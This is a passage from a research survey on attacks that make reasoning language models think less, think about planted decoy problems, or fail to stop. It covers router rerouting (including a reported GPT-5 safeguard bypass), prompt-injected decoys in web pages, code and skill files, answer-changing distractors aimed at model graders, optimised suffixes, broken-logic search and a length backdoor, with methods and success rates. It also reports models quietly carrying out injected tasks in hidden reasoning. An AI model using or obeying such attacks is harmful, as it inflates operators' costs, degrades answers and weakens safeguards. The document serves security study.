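Koh and colleagues suspected that the models gave the inserted marker too little weight when producing later tokens. When they increased that weight, the DeepSeek model stopped properly much more often. But on the 99 competition problems where it had kept reasoning, its accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, so the extra reasoning had been useful. Inserting a marker therefore gives an operator only partial control over thinking, and the same may be true for an attacker. This also makes the results at the smallest budgets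 in the experiments by Wu, Xiang and colleagues harder to interpret. They tested QwQ-32B with as few as 100 reasoning tokens, and the model may have done some of its remaining reasoning in the answer.

### Interrupted reasoning in DeepSeek-R1

Researchers also found that attackers could use prompts containing long chains of reasoning to make the full DeepSeek-R1 write out its thinking and then return an empty answer. This finding grew out of research on reasoning supplied in the input, including *Process or Result?*, in which Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) found that altering the end of a supplied chain of reasoning could make models ignore the correct steps before it.

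There are two competing explanations. An earlier study proposed that the end marker came too early. On this account, the model skipped its reasoning and wrote its summary in the space meant for reasoning, which left nothing for the answer. Cui and Zuo (2025), in *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models*, argue that the marker never came. They ran three tests:

- They made the model write the end marker early. Its visible reasoning broke off at that point, and the rest of the reasoning continued in the answer. In the empty-answer attack, the reasoning is complete and the answer is missing, so an early marker cannot be the cause.
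- They set a very low limit on the length of the final answer. The number of reasoning tokens barely changed, which suggests that the text in the reasoning section was not the summary.
- They took the reasoning from a successful attack and asked the model to continue from it. The model wrote nothing more. When they added the end marker to the same reasoning, it produced a coherent answer.

The third test is the most convincing because adding the end-of-thinking marker restored the answer. It suggests that a model can stop thinking either by writing that marker or by ending its whole output, and that the attack makes it do the latter. The test does not explain why a long chain of reasoning in the prompt has this effect.

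The empty-answer attack needed more than 2,000 tokens of injected text on average and succeeded about 65% of the time. Cui and Zuo shortened the text to 723 tokens, but the shorter version failed when an ordinary user request came before it, as would happen in a real prompt injection. They then built a 109-token attack that exploits the spillover from their first test. The injected text makes the model write the end marker early and gives it an open-ended problem that needs a lot of reasoning. The reasoning continues in the answer until it reaches the answer's length limit, so the user gets a fragment of reasoning instead of a reply. Cui and Zuo report high success rates across several datasets.

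In this attack, the thinking section is short but the model may do more computation than usual, so a count of reasoning tokens alone would be misleading. Koh and colleagues saw a similar spillover when the operator inserted the marker, which makes the effect more credible. Cui and Zuo also used the spillover to expose unsafe material. A reasoning model's hidden thinking can contain harmful content that it would leave out of its answer, and an early marker moves that content into the text the user sees.

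The marker that worked on DeepSeek's official service did nothing on two other Chinese platforms running DeepSeek-R1, which used a different marker. An attacker therefore has to know something about how a company hosts the model, as well as the model itself.

### Sending the question to a weaker model

Many services use a router, a small program that reads each question and decides which of several models should answer it. A typical router estimates the chance that an expensive model would give a better answer than a cheap one, and uses the expensive model when that chance exceeds a threshold. An attacker who can lower the estimate can make the router send a question to a model that thinks less or reasons worse.

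*HRBench* (2026) describes three ways to choose how much thinking a question gets. The model can set the amount implicitly, a router can set it before the model starts, or the model can start in one mode and switch when a signal appears. A think-less attack targets the model's own choice. A router attack acts before the model receives the question, so the user may lose the stronger model's knowledge and safety training as well as its thinking. Raising the stronger model's effort setting does not help if the router sends the question to a weaker model. A check for unusually short reasoning could also miss the attack, since the weaker model may be behaving normally.

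In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) treat this as a separate security problem, which they call control plane integrity, meaning that outsiders should not be able to subvert the decisions about which model handles a question. Their experiments tested the opposite attack, pushing questions to the stronger model, which raises the operator's costs. Stating that a question was complex did not work well, but a short string of tokens found by automated search did, and the same string worked on any question.

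*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in both directions on four open routers. Each router chose between GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker open model, with its threshold set so that it normally sent half the questions to each. The table shows how often an attacker who could see a router's scores changed the router's choice.

| Router | To the stronger model, grade-school mathematics | To the weaker model, grade-school mathematics | To the weaker model, harmful requests |
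|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (a small text classifier) | 98.6% | 74.2% | 23.4% |
| Matrix factorization | 99.2% | 94.8% | 92.4% |
| Similarity to past questions | 89.6% | 71.4% | 44.8% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 | 85.8% | 10.4% | 8.7% |

Downgrading was harder than upgrading on every router, and its success rate was below 60% in most cases. Mathematics questions were the easiest to downgrade. Zhang and colleagues think an odd string of tokens makes a question look more complex, so the router is more likely to send it to the stronger model. In two tests on the Llama router, the strings meant to downgrade questions sent more of them to GPT-4o.

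Where downgrading worked, it did severe damage. On the matrix factorization router, the system's score on the mathematics questions fell from 38.0% to 15.1%, close to the weaker model's 14%. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 42.8% to 73.4%. Few users would want to downgrade their own mathematics questions, so Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker intercepts those questions on their way to the service. With harmful requests, the attacker is the user, so the attack is much easier to carry out.

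A harmful request may reach the weaker model without any attack. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested routers choosing between GPT-4o and Mistral 7B on a standard set of harmful prompts. The routers sent most of them to Mistral, which made harmful answers more likely. Routers are trained to judge difficulty, and a short harmful request may not look difficult.

The best-known deployed router was the one OpenAI launched with GPT-5 in August 2025. Fortune (2025) described GPT-5 as a network of models, some weaker and cheaper than others, with a router that chose one for every job. Zhang and colleagues cite a news report that an attacker got past GPT-5's safeguards by asking a harmful question and adding a brief request for a quick reply. The router sent the question to a faster, less secure model, which answered it. If the report is accurate, plain language was enough to steer a commercial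 router, even though it had worked poorly on the routers Shafran and colleagues tested. But this is a single reported case with no success rate.

Zhang and colleagues also built a detector that screens questions before they reach the router. It caught every published rerouting attack they tried and, on average, wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal questions. An attack designed to avoid the detector would be a harder test. Screening questions may also not be enough if a company retrains its router on past traffic. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that an attacker could then send many chosen questions, see where they go, and bias the router's later decisions. The paper bases this warning on how such routers work and reports no experiment to support it.

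### Current models

OpenAI has since removed the GPT-5 router for many users. According to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025), the company's release notes of December 11, 2025 said that free users and subscribers to the low-cost Go plan would no longer be switched automatically to reasoning models and would get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default. Attackers could no longer target the router for these users, but these users' questions now went to the lighter model without any attack. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had also added a button that lets users cut the thinking short and get an answer immediately.

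Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the think-less experiment on the leading models of 2026, so the newer evidence is indirect. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) studied attacks that disguise injected text as a model's own thinking. Thinking markers in the input still affected some models whose developers had moved to a different format, including GLM 5.3, a recent Chinese model. The size of the effect varied between models, and the study suggests that models recognise their own reasoning more by its style than by its markers. The attacks aimed to make agents leak data, so the results show that forged thinking still influences recent models, but not that it shortens their reasoning.

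Comparing the same model with thinking on and off gives a rough idea of how much an attacker could gain by making it think less. Cisco tested 15 commercial models against attacks that continued over several turns of conversation. Turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the attack success rate by 44.83 percentage points. An attacker who could turn that reasoning off might remove most of the protection.

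Thinking does not protect every model, though. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) tested attacks on agents running on Qwen-Flash, an Alibaba model, by hiding instructions in the data the agents read. Turning thinking on made the attacks more successful in nearly every setting. For ordinary injected instructions in a banking scenario, the success rate rose from 33% to 66%. The paper's explanation is that reasoning made the model better at carrying out complex injected goals but not at spotting them. OpenAI's multiply-by-seven test showed a similar effect at very low levels of reasoning. Cutting thinking short would probably make an injection less likely to work against a model like Qwen-Flash.

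## Attacks that give the model a different problem to think about

A model can think for a long time and still give little thought to the question it has to answer. Alongside the think-less attack, Zaremba and colleagues reported that their models sometimes reasoned far longer than usual for a task of that difficulty. The extra reasoning was not necessarily productive, and the models seemed stuck in loops. The researchers called this nerd sniping and suggested that an attacker could deliberately cause it with text that makes a model use its whole thinking budget on matters unrelated to the rules it should apply.

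Their evidence that attackers could do this was thin. In some runs, their automated attacker found such a strategy on its own. The researchers called it a "distraction attack" and reported that the target could use an abnormally large amount of compute under it, but they gave no success rates. A monitor that looks for unusually short reasoning would miss such an attack. Raising the effort setting might not help either, because the extra tokens could also go to the distraction.

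Researchers have since built distractions deliberately. Some only increase the model's computation and leave the answer correct, while others are meant to change the answer.

### How OverThink works

In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted decoy problems in outside text that an application reads. The decoys are irrelevant tasks that use up reasoning tokens. The researchers released the attack in February 2025, and their 2026 revision adds newer models and coding agents.

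In a typical case, a user asks a chatbot a question, and the chatbot fetches a web page that the attacker has edited. The user pays a flat subscription or nothing, cares only about the answer and never sees the reasoning. The company running the chatbot is the victim because it pays for every reasoning token. The attacker must be able to edit a source that the chatbot is likely to fetch, and to send ordinary queries to the target model or a substitute model. They do not need the model's weights or control over the user's question.

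Let R(q, z) be the number of reasoning tokens the model produces for question q when it reads outside text z. Because this number varies from run to run, the attacker looks for the altered text z* that maximizes the expected value of R(q, z*). The attacker also needs the answer to stay close to the one the original text would have produced and to contain no trace of the decoy, since a user might report a wrong or strange answer and expose the attack.

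Standard automated attacks do not suit these goals. They adjust an input until a particular output becomes likely, but here the attacker has no particular output in mind and wants any reasoning that is long enough. Kumar and colleagues therefore searched over problems:

1. They chose a type of problem on which models think for a long time.
2. They searched for the version of that problem that absorbed the most tokens.
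3. They wrote surrounding text that gave the model a plausible reason to solve the decoy and kept the solution out of the visible answer.
4. They inserted the result into a page, document or file.

In the third step, a decoy can fail by looking suspicious or by requiring too much work. The researchers compared three wordings on a murder-mystery question. With the first, the model judged the extra task inappropriate and answered from the story alone. The second included a decoy so complicated that the model skipped most of the calculations and assumed a result. With the third, the model worked through the whole decoy and then named the suspect.

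### Why Sudoku absorbs more thinking than olympiad problems

To choose a type of decoy, Kumar and colleagues measured how many reasoning tokens three models spent on six kinds of problem.

| Problem | o1 | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20,588 | 25,561 | 17,092 | 21,080 |
| Markov decision processes | 13,331 | 14,400 | 17,067 | 14,932 |
| ARC (abstract pattern puzzles) | 14,170 | 9,978 | 9,452 | 11,200 |
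| 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad | 6,259 | 7,916 | 12,595 | 8,923 |
| SimpleBench (everyday reasoning questions) | 1,645 | 800 | 3,646 | 2,030 |
| Quantum problems | 550 | 883 | 2,959 | 1,464 |

Harder problems did not necessarily take more thinking. The olympiad problems are far harder for people than a Sudoku but took less than half as many tokens. The researchers suggest that a model keeps going as long as it can check its own steps. In a Sudoku, every digit can be tested against simple rules, so the model often finds a mistake and tries again. Beyond some level of difficulty, the model can no longer tell whether a step is right, so it has little basis for exploring further and stops sooner. Many small, checkable steps therefore keep the probability of stopping at each step low for longer.

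This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not test it, because a Sudoku also requires many steps. An experiment would have to vary the number of steps independently of how easy they are to check.

The main experiments used Markov decision processes, which model a system that moves between states at random and collects rewards along the way. Working out the value of each state takes a long series of small calculations, each easy to check.

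Searching for the best version of a decoy is hard because the measurements are noisy. Kumar and colleagues treat the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, which is like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each decoy is a machine, each query to the model is a play, and the reward is the length of the reasoning. The searcher has to divide a limited number of queries between decoys that have done well and new ones that might do better.

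They ran each decoy several times and scored it by the average logarithm of its token count. On a log scale, a rise from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens counts the same as one from 10,000 to 20,000, which keeps small differences and occasional extreme runs from dominating the score. A language model then wrote new versions based on a random selection of high-scoring decoys, and the cycle repeated. The researchers had to push the language model towards unusual versions, because otherwise it produced near-copies and the search stalled.

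They tested the search on 50 factual questions from FreshQA, which they paired with Wikipedia pages. One kind of decoy could go into any page, and the other was written to fit the page's topic.

| Decoy | GPT-5 tokens | GPT-5 accuracy | DeepSeek-R1 tokens | DeepSeek-R1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 560 | 86% | 550 | 90% |
| Generic | 3,600 | 88% | 3,200 | 86% |
| Generic, after search | 11,900 | 80% | 6,300 | 78% |
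| Fitted to the page | 13,600 | 86% | 6,800 | 82% |
| Fitted to the page, after search | 15,500 | 86% | 12,800 | 80% |

The search found decoys with about three times the effect of the generic decoy on GPT-5 and about twice the effect on DeepSeek-R1. The strongest decoys were less well hidden, though. The score for keeping the decoy out of the answer fell from 100% to 90% on GPT-5 and to 80% on DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy also fell by ten percentage points, or five questions.

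### Results across models

Searching for decoys was too expensive to repeat at scale, so Kumar and colleagues compared nine models using the generic decoy without search. They used 100 questions from FreshQA, 100 from SQuAD, which pairs each question with a short passage, and 150 reasoning puzzles based on long stories. The table gives average reasoning tokens without and with the decoy for five of the models.

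| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD | Murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 | 160 → 7,440 | 1,300 → 7,710 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 | 160 → 6,120 | 1,180 → 5,680 |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 | 150 → 2,940 | 1,030 → 5,770 |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 | 140 → 2,870 | 670 → 1,810 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 | 220 → 4,450 | 380 → 710 |

On SQuAD, o1's reasoning grew 46-fold, mostly because the original questions needed so little thinking. Under attack, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 tokens on every set of questions. The decoy therefore added a roughly fixed number of tokens, so an operator answering easy questions would see the largest percentage increase in their bill. Grok's reasoning model used the most tokens under attack, more than 10,500 on every set. The decoy barely affected DeepSeek-R1 on the story puzzles but made it use thousands of extra tokens on the factual questions.

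The attack usually had little effect on accuracy. On FreshQA, accuracy never fell by more than four points, and o1's rose by four. The largest drop was on the murder mysteries, where Claude 3.7 went from 80% to 66%, though some of that drop could be chance because there were so few puzzles of each type.

Lowering the requested effort reduced the extra token use but did not prevent it. On o1, the decoy raised the average from 350 tokens to 4,940 at low effort, from 750 to 7,310 at medium and from 810 to 10,180 at high. An attacked question at low effort still used about six times as many tokens as an ordinary question at high effort. A cap at the 25,000 tokens that OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve would not have cut off a typical attack either, since the highest average in these experiments was 15,500.

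Decoys also transferred between models. The researchers optimised a decoy on one model and tried it on others:

| Optimised on | Increase on o1 | Increase on o1-mini | Increase on DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 18.1× | 6.2× | 12.0× |
| o1-mini | 2.9× | 16.8× | 7.5× |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4× | 4.4× | 10.5× |

The bottom-left figure matters most for security because anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, search for a decoy on their own hardware, and then use it against a commercial model without first sending that model any suspicious queries.

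Newer models were no more resistant to the same kind of attack. OpenAI's o3-mini used 2,180 tokens per question and GPT-5 used 3,610, while Claude 3.7 used 1,710 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900. A higher count under attack shows greater vulnerability only if the newer model doesn't also think longer about ordinary questions. This is true of the OpenAI models, which both used about 560 tokens on the FreshQA questions without a decoy. At the prices in the paper, the reasoning on a thousand attacked questions cost about $10 on o3-mini and $36 on GPT-5. On Fable 5, at $50 per million output tokens, it would cost about $195.

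### Coding agents, images and robots

Coding agents read many files that other people wrote. Kumar and colleagues planted decoys in three kinds of file: the README that introduces a software project, the code itself, and skill files, which contain instructions that an agent loads for a particular type of task. They ran 30 tasks, such as writing a blackjack game, with each kind of file. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens.

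| Agent and model | No decoy | README | Code | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 186 | 729 | 752 | 795 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 225 | 319 | 253 | 622 |
| OpenCode (Kimi K2.6) | 722 | 8,716 | 7,269 | 9,175 |

The agents passed all their software tests in every condition, so a developer checking the finished program would have seen nothing wrong. In one OpenCode run, the blackjack request took 215 reasoning tokens without the decoy and 9,693 with it.

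Reasoning token counts understate the attack's effect on Codex and Claude Code. With a poisoned skill file, output tokens rose from 2,657 to 9,929 on Codex and from about 2,500 to 10,545 on Claude Code, because the agents often wrote extra programs to solve the decoy problem. A limit on reasoning would not have stopped this extra output. Each agent ran a different model, so OpenCode's much larger increase in reasoning could come from the agent software or from its model, Kimi K2.6.

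A decoy also has more chances to work on an agent, because an agent makes many decisions in a row and usually rereads its whole history before each one. *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this. The first stage gets the agent to open a page that the attacker controls. The page contains a demanding problem and standing instructions that remain in the agent's history and lengthen its reasoning on later steps. In tests on agents that shop online, handle email and operate a computer, reasoning tokens rose by up to ten times, while accuracy stayed close to normal.

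Li and colleagues leave the task intact because an agent that makes mistakes often stops early or falls back on a simpler routine, which limits the bill. They mainly assume that the attacker has full access to the model's weights, a stronger assumption than in the OverThink study, but they also discuss versions that need only ordinary access.

Images produced smaller effects. Kumar and colleagues added irrelevant material to 15 images of everyday objects, such as labels in other languages or an unusual art style, and asked simple questions about the objects. Reasoning rose 2.7-fold on Kimi K2.6, 2.2-fold on GPT-5 and 1.5-fold on Claude Sonnet 5. These figures are preliminary because the sample was so small. Some of the extra reasoning may also have been sensible, since the altered images contained more information.

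Text in a camera's view can delay the responses of robots that use language models. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) tested three models that take images and text. Arbitrary long text in the scene had almost no effect, with response times 0.97 to 1.04 times normal. Text chosen to pose a hypothetical conflict and call for step-by-step reasoning slowed the models by 2.2 to 2.7 times. In one driving example, the fastest response took 12.4 seconds to produce an action and the slowest took 47.7. Delays this long could be dangerous in a moving vehicle.

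Rodionov and colleagues found that a long passage of Shakespeare shortened thinking, so irrelevant text alone does not necessarily lengthen it. A decoy problem seems to lengthen thinking because it gives the model something to work out, which the Shakespeare passage does not.

### Decoys that change the answer

OverThink's attacker needs the answer to stay correct, but other attackers might want it to be wrong. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues at Amazon (2025), tests attacks that pair a planted problem with an instruction that conflicts with the model's main task, so that the model cannot do both. The planted problems range from simple arithmetic to competition mathematics and programming. The paper also tests plain injected instructions with no problem attached, so readers can see how much the problem itself contributes. The table gives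 results for DeepSeek-R1, with accuracy followed by the average number of reasoning and answer tokens.

| Injected text | General knowledge | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% (941) | 49.8% (347) |
| Plain instructions | under 1% (542) | 46.2% (533) |
| Instruction with arithmetic | under 1% (1,649) | 38.4% (1,086) |
| Instruction with competition mathematics | under 1% (4,928) | 22.3% (3,343) |
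| Instruction with a programming problem | under 1% (4,739) | 9.2% (3,994) |

On general-knowledge questions, a plain injected instruction was enough to ruin DeepSeek-R1's answers, and the model wrote less than usual. Adding a decoy problem only made it use more tokens. On tool use, plain instructions had little effect, and the decoy problems that used the most tokens did the most damage. Distraction therefore seems to matter when the model would otherwise resist the injected instruction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the decoy problem is not the main factor, which fits the general-knowledge results but not DeepSeek-R1's results on tool use.

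Vulnerability varied widely between models. On the general-knowledge questions, a planted problem lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 99.0% to between 84.9% and 89.9%, and Qwen3-8B's from 84.0% to 12.8% or less.

The attack is especially worrying when a model grades other models' work. An author could hide a hard math problem in a submission, with an instruction to give a higher score if the problem is solved. When DeepSeek-R1 chose the better of two responses, plain injected instructions cut its accuracy from 70.5% to 2.6%, and every kind of planted problem cut it to about 1% or less.

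Zhang and colleagues also sorted distracted responses by how openly the model had followed the injected text. In 75% of DeepSeek-R1's distracted responses, the model carried out the planted task in its reasoning, but the final answer showed no sign of it. The figure was 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 54% for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model. Another language model did the sorting, so the percentages are approximate. If a service hides the reasoning, its users could not tell from such an answer that the model had carried out an injected task.

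Training can reduce the problem. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of correct responses to distracting prompts, its average accuracy on attacked general-knowledge questions rose from about 4% to 58%, still below its normal 84%.

Distraction can also affect safety. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that long harmless reasoning before a harmful request can weaken a model's refusal.

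### Recovering from inserted thoughts

The harm a distraction does depends on whether the model returns to the original question and how much extra thinking it uses to get there. Researchers have studied this by writing unwanted text directly into the thinking of open models and letting them continue. Two such studies reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that models usually recover when their reasoning is disturbed partway through. They tested nine open models on problems that all nine could solve, including 600 in mathematics. They cut off each model's own correct reasoning at one of five points between 10% and 90% of the way through and disturbed it in one of seven ways. The model then continued from there eight times, and it counted as robust on a problem if at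 least five attempts reached the right answer.

Most models scored nearly perfectly under most disturbances. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well, and disturbances near the start did more harm than later ones. When the researchers inserted up to five consecutive wrong steps, the two strongest models still answered more than 99% of the problems correctly.

However, the models used extra tokens to recover. The table shows the change in reasoning length, excluding the inserted text. The medians are across the nine models.

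| Disturbance | Median change | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct step written by another model | +6% | 0% | +404% |
| A wrong step | +16% | +9% | +390% |
| Random characters | +18% | +6% | +502% |
| A false mathematical fact | +20% | +11% | +392% |
| The opening of an unrelated chain of thought | +35% | +21% | +441% |
| An unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% | +53% | +665% |
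| The reasoning so far, paraphrased | −37% | −62% | +331% |

The medians are more informative than the averages, because one model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote more than four times as much after every disturbance, including a correct step. A wrong step added little to a typical model's remaining work, but an irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph more than doubled it, even though the model usually recognised the paragraph as irrelevant. Rodionov and colleagues found that irrelevant text in the prompt shortened the thinking instead, so the effect evidently depends on where the text appears.

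Von Recum and colleagues traced recovery to expressions of doubt, such as remarks that something looks wrong. These made up about 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning, became much more common right after a disturbance, and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing the reasoning cut the rate to about 7%. The models then continued in the more confident style, usually stopped sooner and made more mistakes than after any other change. This suggests a link to the think-less attack, since a change of style alone could shorten the checking.

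Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, got much worse results. They tested models including versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When they showed a model a chain of thought about a different question and asked whether it addressed the question at hand, the larger models were almost always right. When they put the same text at the start of the model's own thinking, accuracy fell sharply, in the worst case by 92% of its original value.

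Larger models were not more resistant. When the inserted text was only the first tenth of an irrelevant chain of thought, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures. In 28, the model continued with the irrelevant topic. In 29, it checked its reasoning at least once, but only within the irrelevant problem, and never detected that it was answering the wrong question.

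The studies probably differ mainly because of where the text was inserted. Von Recum and colleagues left most of the model's correct reasoning in place, so it had something to return to, while Yang and colleagues replaced the opening, so the model's thinking contained no trace of the real question. Early disturbances did the most harm in von Recum and colleagues' study, which supports this explanation. Adding the word "Wait" after the opening of an unrelated chain of thought improved recovery by 20.5 percentage points when the disturbance came a tenth of the way through, but by only 6.7 points near the end. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a similar prompt to think again helped with wrong or misdirected reasoning, but accuracy reached at most about half its normal level. An instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

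An attacker who can only edit a web page cannot normally write into a model's thinking. But as Yang and colleagues point out, some models run searches and programs while they think, so hostile text can arrive partway through. A page fetched late in a task is closer to von Recum and colleagues' experiment, in which the model usually recovered but used extra tokens, while a decoy that the model takes up before considering the user's question is closer to Yang and colleagues' experiment. OverThink's decoys could often come first, yet the models mostly returned to the user's question, probably because the planted text instructed them to.

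## Attacks that keep a model from stopping

Some attacks lengthen a model's thinking without giving it a second problem, by keeping the stopping probability hᵢ low at every step. If that probability had the same value h throughout, the thinking would last 1/h tokens on average, so halving h would double the average length. Using more thinking as a defence relies on the thinking ending within the operator's budget, which these attacks try to prevent.

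### Overthinking without an attacker

Reasoning models have trouble stopping even on some harmless inputs. *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi et al., 2026) contains 150 prompts whose best response is short, often just a statement that the question has no answer. Some prompts cite documents that don't exist, some ask for a detail the text never gives, and some contain arithmetic that contradicts itself. The researchers gave 25 of the prompts to colleagues, who got 82% right and usually needed no more than 20 words.

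The reasoning models used up to 70 times as many tokens as GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model used as the baseline for how many tokens a prompt needs. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs quickly identified conflicting quantities in a recipe problem, then wrote more than 29,000 tokens trying to reconcile them. A 14-billion-parameter model repeated one passage 120 times. Raising the requested effort made little difference for the open model gpt-oss-120b, which got about 41% of the prompts right at high effort, 37% at medium and 39% at low.

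Questions with a missing premise show the problem more cleanly because each can be compared with a solvable version. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) deleted one necessary number from each of 582 grade-school math problems and checked by hand that each altered problem was unsolvable. The table compares average response lengths.

| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, one number missing | Responses that pointed out the gap |
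|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (chat model) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when the problem had no solution, while GPT-4o wrote about the same amount either way. All of the reasoning models except o1 were also less likely than GPT-4o to point out the gap.

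The models' reasoning usually indicated that something was wrong with the problem. In 95.5% of its responses, DeepSeek-R1 questioned whether the problem was solvable, on average at about the second step, but its final answer acknowledged the missing information in only 16.5%. In between, the reasoning models reread the question, guessed what the user meant, tried an assumption and rejected it, then started again. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" appeared about 45 times in a typical DeepSeek-R1 response to an unsolvable problem, and about four times when the problem was complete.

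Fan and colleagues suspect that training causes this behaviour, because it rewards correct answers and puts too little limit on length. After they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter chat model on only 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, it wrote longer answers, especially to unsolvable problems, and pointed out the gap less often. The experiment shows how distilled models can pick up the behaviour, but it doesn't explain how DeepSeek-R1 acquired it.

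These results mean that an attacker can exploit a flaw the model already has. A model that stops once an answer passes its own checks has no natural stopping point when no answer can pass them. The attacker only has to find inputs that keep the model in this state, or another way to keep the probability of stopping low.

### Four kinds of attack

Researchers have prolonged thinking in four main ways, which differ in what the attacker needs and in what happens to the answer.

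| Attack | What the attacker needs | Increase in length | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | The model's weights | 3 to 9 times, on small models | Accuracy about the same or higher |
| Problem with broken logic | About 60 queries to the model | 1.3 to 25 times on average | Often no correct answer exists |
| Irrelevant sentence | Queries to a cheaper model | More than doubled on 6% to 33% of problems | Somewhat more errors |
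| Backdoor | Part of the training data, then a trigger in the input | 7 to 18 times on competition mathematics, 30 to 64 times on grade-school problems | Accuracy mostly held on larger models, collapsed on some small ones |

The increases aren't directly comparable because they come from different models and questions, and an easy question with a short normal response makes any increase look large.

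### Optimised suffixes

The most direct attack lowers the probability of the end marker itself. Si, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, added ten tokens to the end of each question and chose them as follows:

1. They had the model write a long response, up to 3,000 tokens, to serve as a target.
2. They scored each candidate suffix on three things: how probable it made the target, how probable it made words that tend to open a new line of reasoning, and how improbable it made stopping.
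3. They used the model's gradients to find promising token swaps and kept improving the suffix for 1,000 steps per question.

The score for stopping is (1/n) Σ (hᵢ + eᵢ), where n is the length of the target, hᵢ is the stopping probability as before, and eᵢ is the probability that the model ends its whole output at position i. The goal of the search is to minimize this score.

Counting every token of the target worked badly for the first part of the score because the model can predict most of a long text without seeing the question. So Si and colleagues counted only the 1% of tokens that depended most on the prompt.

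The attack was tested on two small distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 50 questions from each of two sets of mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, it increased the Llama-based version's reasoning from 574 tokens to 1,914 and the Qwen-based version's from 169 to 1,531. Ten random tokens had almost no effect, so the increase came from the tokens the search chose.

The researchers showed how much the end marker mattered by testing parts of the score separately on the Llama model. Making the target more probable alone raised the reasoning to 1,100 tokens. Adding the words that open new lines of reasoning raised it only to 1,169, while adding the penalty on stopping instead raised it to 1,447. All three together raised it to 1,914.

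The Llama model's accuracy rose from 70% to 92% under attack, or 11 more correct answers out of 50. Muennighoff and colleagues saw a smaller gain when they blocked the end marker themselves. As in their experiment, the extra thinking probably let the model correct mistakes. Users would see better answers, but the average response took 55 seconds instead of 22 and used almost three times as much energy.

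The attack takes a lot of work to prepare, because the attacker needs the model's weights and a separate search for each question. Its transfer to other models is mixed, though Si and colleagues call it strong. Suffixes found on the Qwen version added about 400 reasoning tokens on o1-mini and o3-mini, nearly tripling their short responses, but lengthened DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by only about a fifth. Suffixes found on the Llama version slightly shortened DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Si and colleagues suggest that a suffix transfers better when both models divide text into tokens in the same way, as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen do.

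### Problems with broken logic

An attacker who can only send text to a model can search for unsolvable problems automatically. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Overthink*, did this with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates in a population, recombines and alters them, and repeats. They first split each mathematics problem into its premises and its final question, then ran the search:

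1. They sent ten problems to the target model and scored each response by its length and by the number of words that signal hesitation or self-correction.
2. They kept the highest-scoring problems and chose others at random, favouring high scores.
3. They swapped questions or premises between problems, so that a problem might end with a question about something else, and sometimes deleted a premise or added an unrelated one.
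4. They repeated the cycle for five generations, which took about 60 queries per model.

The table shows average response lengths on competition mathematics for the original problems, problems with a premise removed by hand, and problems the search found.

| Model | Original | Premise removed by hand | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 355 | 4,323 | 8,817 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 3,618 | 7,184 | 13,007 |
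| o3 | 416 | 1,177 | 1,618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,889 | 8,043 | 12,147 |

Wang and colleagues highlight a 26.1-fold increase in the length of DeepSeek-R1's longest response after the attack. Its average length rose almost as much, but the averages for o3 and Gemini rose only about fourfold. On elementary-school problems, the search raised Gemini's average only from 455 to 594. These figures come from the last round of a search that favours long responses, and length varies by chance between runs, so running the same problems again might not reproduce the full increase.

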